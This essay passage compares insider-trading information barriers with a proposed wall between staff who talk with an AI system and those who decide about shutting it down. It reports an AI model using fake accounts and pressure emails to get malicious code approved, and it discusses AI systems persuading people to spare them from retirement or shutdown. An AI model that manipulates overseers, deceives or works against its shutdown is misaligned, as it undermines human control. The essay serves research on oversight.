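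Before 2000, executives who favoured certain analysts were often speaking for the company, and much of this was lawful, so these conversations were not necessarily leaks like those in the Boston case. The study shows that valuable information can pass through a personal tie, and that a rule with penalties can apparently stop most of the flow even though the friendships remain. Another possibility is that some executives kept talking but analysts no longer dared to use what they heard in published recommendations.

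*The Small World of Investing* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that mutual fund managers invested more in companies whose directors had attended the same schools. These investments outperformed the managers' other holdings by up to 7.8 percent a year. The gains were concentrated around company news. That fits private information better than a general liking for familiar companies, though a manager who understood a company well might also anticipate its news.

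Reunions offer another test, because they change how much former classmates talk without changing what they studied. Kelly Shue used them in *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (2013). Harvard Business School had assigned students to sections at random, so people in the same section were no more alike at the outset than people in different sections. Years later, companies run by executives from the same section had more similar pay and takeover policies than companies run by other members of the same class. The similarity was more than twice as strong in the year after a reunion.

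Random assignment removes most of the doubt about shared background, and the timing suggests that contact is the cause. Researchers can apply the same logic to hedge-fund managers by comparing how closely classmates' trades match before and after they meet. A match that appeared only afterwards would be hard to explain by similar training. It still would not prove that anyone had passed on a secret, because classmates can exchange lawful opinions at a reunion. Shue's executives may only have discussed how to run a company.

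The Boston defendants could make a similar argument. Several of them belonged to a WhatsApp group called "Brothers in the Market", which mostly discussed share trading. Relatives who discuss shares will often buy the same ones, and a group that trades a lot will sometimes buy a takeover target. But the authorities have more evidence than similar trades. The SEC connects the purchases to the dates on which Nourafchan opened the files, to coded messages about when a deal would happen, and to payments afterwards. The innocent explanation may be harder to dismiss for a trader at the end of the chain, who could have acted on a relative's enthusiasm without knowing where it came from. The SEC has to show that each trader knew the source had broken a duty, or recklessly ignored the signs.

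School records would also miss most of the ties in this case. A database of universities might connect Nourafchan with Yadgarov, Gershowitz and the Wachtell lawyer, but not with a childhood friend, that friend's in-laws or his brother's hairdresser. These hidden ties make the measured effect of a friendship too small. Suppose investors with a tie to a company earn 10 points a year more than those without one. If one in five of the investors recorded as unconnected has a hidden tie, that group's average rises by 2 points and the measured gap is only 8.

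### Friends on both sides of one barrier

Most of the ties in these cases and studies connect someone inside the organisation that held the secret to someone outside it. Nourafchan allegedly recruited two lawyers at other firms, Wachtell and Weil. Inside his own firms he allegedly didn't need a friend's help, because he could get what he wanted from the document system. Viggiano's friends, the analysts' former classmates, the hairdresser and the hedge fund trader in the Morgan Stanley employee's holiday house were also outsiders.

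An information barrier between two departments therefore does little to prevent this kind of leak. It can limit how many people learn a secret, but those people can still tell their relatives and friends. Firms can monitor their employees' trading, but this will not reveal trades made on a tip that passed through a brother and a hairdresser.

The cases are weaker evidence about friendships that cross an internal barrier. Former teammates, people who joined the firm together and couples can end up on opposite sides, and they have more chances to talk than friends who work in different cities. They also have less to gain if the profit goes to the firm and not to them. For example, nobody paid Citigroup's managers for their awkward conversations in August 2005. Ahern's category of business associates does not show whether the extra contact matters more than the smaller reward, because it does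 not separate colleagues divided by a barrier from other business contacts.

No study appears to have measured social ties across a barrier inside one firm and tested whether more information passes where the ties are closer. Martin and Chen, Haselmann and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues looked for information crossing barriers within banking groups but did not record which employees knew each other. The school-tie studies recorded something about who knew whom, but among people who worked for different organisations. Bittner and colleagues measured business ties between banks, not friendships between employees.

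A bank could supply much of the data for such a study. It has records of who used to work on the same team, who joined in the same year, who calls whom, and what its traders bought and sold. A researcher could compare traders who used to work with the bankers on a deal with traders who did not, looking at how each group traded the client's shares before and after the bank learned the secret. But if the traders with old colleagues on the deal did better, the study would give the SEC evidence for a case against the bank under Section 15(g).

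## Walls between people who talk with an AI system and people who decide about it

An AI company could divide its staff as a bank does, into interlocutors and deciders. Interlocutors would question a new system, test it and record what it did. Deciders would see only evidence, such as test results, incident records and written findings. They would never talk with the system, so if it could talk people into sparing it, it would have no chance to do so with anyone who had that power.

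The worry behind this proposal predates today's chatbots. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI system that its makers isolate and use only to answer questions. Such a system might still get its controllers to release it through social manipulation, pretended benevolence, blackmail or bribery. People had already tested this in informal role-play, with one person as the AI and another as its supervisor, and the AI player succeeded surprisingly often. Because the role-play involved no real AI system, it is weak evidence about how a company's staff would behave.

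*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) covers half of the barrier, the selection of people who talk with the system. Only a very small number of people need to talk directly with a contained system, so a company can screen and train them carefully. The guidelines also warn that an employee might release the system for ideological reasons. The other half of the barrier is taking power away from the people who talk with the system. AI safety writers have sketched this informally. A dedicated group would do all the talking, have no other access to the company's infrastructure, and be barred from later moving into a job that sets the company's direction.

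*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI system tried to persuade a real person. During a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from another and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve it. The people involved were alert enough to stop it. Mythos 5 was trying to pass a test, not to escape a shutdown, and the maintainer worked outside Anthropic.

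Levy and colleagues also wrote five scenarios of persuasion inside AI companies, including one in which a research director drops a promising safety programme. They asked eight experts to rank the scenarios by risk. None of them ranked the research director scenario first, but apart from that, nearly every scenario received every rank from at least one expert. Levy and colleagues discuss safeguards that include monitoring, paraphrasing a system's messages and training staff to resist manipulation, but not separating the people who talk with a system from those who decide about it. A company might still separate the two groups without saying so publicly.

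The barrier would protect the decision to stop a system, but someone must also carry out that decision. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single switch can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs across many computers. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. The engineers who operate those defences could refuse or delay, which in practice makes them deciders, so the barrier would have to cover them too.

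### Why the barrier might leak

The record of banks and law firms suggests that the system's influence would reach the deciders anyway, through the interlocutors. This prediction depends on three premises:

- Interlocutors and deciders share offices, managers and friends.
- People pass things on through such ties.
- What they pass on changes decisions.

Groups within a company normally share offices and managers. Banks tried for decades to avoid this, but they still had executives and risk managers who saw both sides of their information barriers. Someone at an AI company has to hire the people who talk with the system, judge their work and read their findings, and that person will probably also advise the people who decide about the system. The company could move the two groups into different buildings under different managers, but it could not forbid existing friendships between them.

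AI companies also have a difficulty that banks do not, because their deciders probably use the company's products. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, many people inside and outside the company were fond of that older model. A decider who has spent a year talking with one version of a system may already be well disposed towards the next. A strict barrier would need deciders who had never used the technology or had given it up, and they might be worse at judging evidence about it.

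The evidence that people pass on information is strongest where they had something to gain, as at Morgan Stanley and allegedly in the Boston law-firm case. The evidence of accidental leaks, which the courts feared in law firms, is much weaker. People who talk with an AI system would have little money to gain from its survival, but someone who has come to like or trust it may want to speak up for it. The currency dealers and funds that kept their secrets could work without each other, and regulators could punish a weak barrier. But the people who decide about an AI system need the findings of those who talk with it.

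The least certain premise is that a leak would change a decision. A trader who hears of a takeover knows which shares to buy, but someone deciding about an AI system who hears that a colleague has come to trust it has learned only an opinion, and may discount it.

### Facts in, persuasion out

The proposed barrier has to let facts through and stop persuasion, whereas a bank's barrier has to stop facts. This is difficult because one sentence can both inform and persuade. If someone who talks with the system reports that it gave distressed answers when told about its shutdown, the deciders receive both a finding they may need and an appeal to their sympathy.

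Forms with fixed questions and numerical answers would remove much of the appeal, but influence can also enter through the choice of numbers. Suppose that the company will not release a system that misbehaves in more than 10 percent of tests, and that this one misbehaves in 3 of 20, or 15 percent. Someone who talks with the system and has come to trust it may sincerely conclude that two of the bad results came from faulty tests and leave them out. The rate falls to 1 in 18, or under 6 percent, and the system passes. The system has then influenced the decision even though the deciders saw only evidence. The company could prevent this particular leak by fixing the rules for excluding tests before anyone talks with the system, or by having staff who never talk with it decide which tests to exclude.

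An argument for mercy towards an AI system may lose more than a stock tip does when people pass it on, because the argument is longer. A remark about cold weather jackets was enough to start a hedge fund trader selling Canada Goose shares. Tips in the Boston case lost details along the chain but kept the important part, that someone was about to buy the company. A decider who hears the argument for mercy second-hand gets a shorter version, which may leave out the steps that made it convincing, from someone who may not know how to answer objections.

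This difference makes the barrier more effective, with two exceptions. Someone who talks with the system could paste its words into a report, or ask it to draft the report, and the whole argument would then cross the barrier intact. A trusted colleague could also sway a decider without giving a reason, by saying something as short as a tip, such as "I've worked with it for months, and I wouldn't shut it down." Similarly, Citigroup's trader could have inferred more from an unexplained order than his manager intended.

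A tipper knows he is breaking the law. Passi lied to a seller to cover his leaks, and the Boston defendants allegedly used prepaid phones. A colleague convinced by an AI system thinks he is helping, so the threat of punishment will deter him less, and he may feel obliged to speak. He also has no reason to hide, which should make his influence easier to notice than a tip. But a rule that silenced him would also silence someone who had talked with the system and found a real flaw in the case for shutting it down, or a real danger in keeping it.

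Leaks through this wall, like leaks of litigation secrets, also don't show up in trading records. A decider who has become slightly more lenient produces only one verdict, on a system unlike the previous one, and can honestly give other reasons for it.

The system may also have a good case. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, and it now interviews them before retirement to record their preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and gave it a newsletter in response to its request for somewhere to share its "musings". Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users, citing,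 among other reasons, its distinctive character and popularity.

These interviews pass a model's stated wishes to the people who decide about it, which the barrier is meant to prevent. The company has not promised to act on every preference, and the requests it did grant were easy ones. A company could have both the interviews and the barrier if the deciders received a model's wishes in a fixed form, labeled with their source. But a barrier that kept out every plea would also keep out any justified ones.

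### What the persuasion experiments measured

Two large studies in 2026 measured how far AI systems can influence the people who talk with them. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group talked with an AI system about something non-political.

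The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how many points each group moved its listeners, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved theirs. The last row, which compares the debaters with the AI systems, comes from one experiment, and the other rows pool three.

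| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked with an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

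The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI systems had to match human length and speed, their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart.

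Someone who talks with the system and repeats its case to a decider over lunch also works at human speed. If the system persuades by volume, most of its advantage should disappear in the retelling. That is a good reason to forbid people who talk with the system from passing on its text.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company might therefore ask interlocutors to wait after their last conversation with a system before advising on what happens to it. But the participants had short conversations about public policy, whereas an interlocutor might talk with the system every day for months. The study does not show whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

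The other study found a much smaller effect from persuasion that people do not notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

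After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation had shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

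That reassurance applies less to interlocutors, whose job is to talk with the system. They will often ask it about its own aims and future, the subject on which it might try to persuade them. Their position is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, except that they know what to expect.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people that a chatbot's purpose was to persuade them cut its effect by 6.8 points. Those people argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. A company can give the same warning to staff who talk with its AI system. But when one of them repeats the system's argument to a friend who makes decisions about the system, the friend hears it without the warning, as the speaker's own opinion. Requiring staff to say when an argument came from the system would restore some of the protection,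 if they remembered where they got it.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI systems persuade people better than human experts do in studies, but he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use these systems. His argument is about the public, which is busy and hard to reach. A few employees who talk with a system all day are easier to reach, and a change in their opinions would not show up in an election.

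Both studies recorded the opinions only of people who had talked with the AI system, not of their friends or managers, so neither measured influence that one person relays to another. The persuaders and listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were strangers, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) comes a little closer by testing whether people conform after seeing another participant in the conversation give way, but that participant was an AI agent. None of this work shows how much of a 13-point shift in someone who talked with the AI system would reach a decider.

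### The return of GPT-4o

In one well-documented case, people who talked with an AI system changed a decision about it. On 6–7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed access to the older GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) writes that thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

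On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for subscribers, according to the blog of software developer Willison (2025). By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. He later admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

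Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the campaign's hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent said the writer depended on it for work. Protests about rights were associated with complaints that OpenAI had taken away users' choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate in public, so these figures describe the campaigners and not GPT-4o's users in general. Some users went from missing the model to organising on its behalf. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 6,262, about 11 percent, that concerned petitions and other collective action.

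OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had kept GPT-4o because some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Users could oppose its retirement even if the model never asked them to defend it.

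The episode supports the premise that the feelings of people who talk with an AI system can change decisions about it, but it is otherwise a poor match for the proposed barrier. The users were customers, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to please them whether or not their arguments convinced anyone. Their message reached Altman publicly rather than through friends, and he could talk with the model himself at any time. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its products, so it gave up much less by reversing the decision than it would have if it had judged the model dangerous.

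The reprieve was also short. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, and some tried to keep a version running themselves through OpenAI's developer service, according to Fortune (2026). But the company, which had since added warmer conversation styles to its newer models, went ahead. The same kind of appeal that had succeeded when many paying users were surprised and angry failed once few users were left.

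A barrier between two groups of employees would not have kept this protest from the deciders. Once a company releases a system, the system's users far outnumber the company's staff, and deciders read the news. Keeping public opinion from them would be impractical and would exclude legitimate complaints. The barrier is therefore most useful before release, when the company still controls who talks with the system.

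### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that 20 interlocutors each have three ties to deciders, such as a friendship, a former team or a shared manager. Suppose also that each tie has a 2 percent chance of carrying the system's influence across the barrier before a particular decision. These figures are an illustration, since nobody has measured them. There are 60 ties, so if they are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

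1 − 0.98^60 = 1 − 0.30, or about 70 percent.

With five interlocutors and one tie each, the chance would be about 10 percent. This is a reason to let only a few people talk with the system and to choose deciders who don't know them. A company could recruit deciders from outside, but they would depend even more on the interlocutors' written evidence.

The ties are probably not independent, because all the interlocutors talk with the same system, and arguments that convince one of them will probably convince others. Suppose that nine systems in ten never cause a leak, while the tenth is so persuasive that each tie has a 20 percent chance of leaking. The average chance per tie is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one leak for a randomly chosen system is now only about 10 percent, because only one system in ten causes any leaks.

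That system would cause about 12 leaks at once. The deciders would hear the same view from a dozen colleagues and might take their agreement as confirmation, although all of them got it from the same source. The barrier is meant to guard against this kind of system, so the lower figure of 10 percent is not reassuring. It would be more useful to know how the barrier performs against a very persuasive system than how often it leaks on average.

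One leak may also do little harm. A single takeover tip can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to whoever hears it, but a single remark in favour of an AI system may shift one decider slightly. Suppose five deciders vote by majority, and a leak turns one of them from shutting the system down to keeping it. The result changes only if the other four split evenly. If the evidence is strong and each of the four independently has a 90 percent chance of voting for shutdown, the chance of an even split is about 5 percent. If each is equally likely to vote either way, it is 37.5 percent.

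Leaks therefore matter most when the evidence is unclear, as it may often be with a new system. They also matter more if one executive decides alone, or if the person who is won over chairs the meeting and tells the others what to think.

### A test modelled on the trading studies

The trading studies' method could also work here, with deciders' verdicts in place of trades. A company could check whether deciders tend to agree with the interlocutors they know best. But, like the German study, it would have trouble telling leaks from expertise. An interlocutor who likes a system may have noticed something good about it that the tests missed, and a decider who agrees may be responding to the same facts.

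An experiment could avoid this by varying what the interlocutors hear while keeping the evidence the same. Groups of interlocutors would question an AI system, which would argue for its own continued operation in a randomly chosen half of the groups and answer neutrally in the other half. Every panel of deciders would receive the same file of test results, written in advance. Any systematic difference between the panels' verdicts would then have to come from what crossed the barrier.

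The experiment would also need groups in which the people who talk with the system could speak freely with those who decide about it. Comparing these groups with the others would show how much the barrier stopped, which the German study could not measure. The comparison would also show whether the test could detect influence at all, as the clients' response did in the study of currency dealers. The table uses invented figures for the share of panels that vote to keep the system running.

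| | System answers neutrally | System argues for itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free contact | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Barrier | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

On these figures the barrier stopped 15 of the 20 points of influence. A barrier could also score well by stopping everything, including facts that deciders need. So in some groups the system should have a real fault that the people who talk with it can find by questioning it and report to the deciders. With a good barrier, the fault would affect the verdicts but the pleading would not.

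The participants should already know each other, because the prediction is about ties between people. Researchers could recruit friends or colleagues, place them on opposite sides of the wall and record how close they were. They could then compare the deciders who had a friend on the other side with those who did not. This would supply some of the evidence that is missing for banks.

The main obstacle is the number of panels the experiment would need. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points would require about 95 panels in each group, and a difference of 5 points would require about 1,500. Fewer would be needed if deciders rated how strongly they favour a shutdown from 0 to 100, as Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to do for policies. A rating can record a small shift that leaves a vote unchanged. Online volunteers would make large samples possible, but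 they would care less about the decision than a company's staff.

A company could run a smaller version with its own employees and a model it already planned to retire, telling them beforehand that some exercises would involve a system instructed to plead. The warning would probably make the employees who talked with the system more resistant than usual, so the test might understate a leak. The company would also need to be careful about what it published. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from the persuasion experiments, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models. The results would apply only to systems about as persuasive as the one tested, so the company would have to repeat the test as its systems improved.
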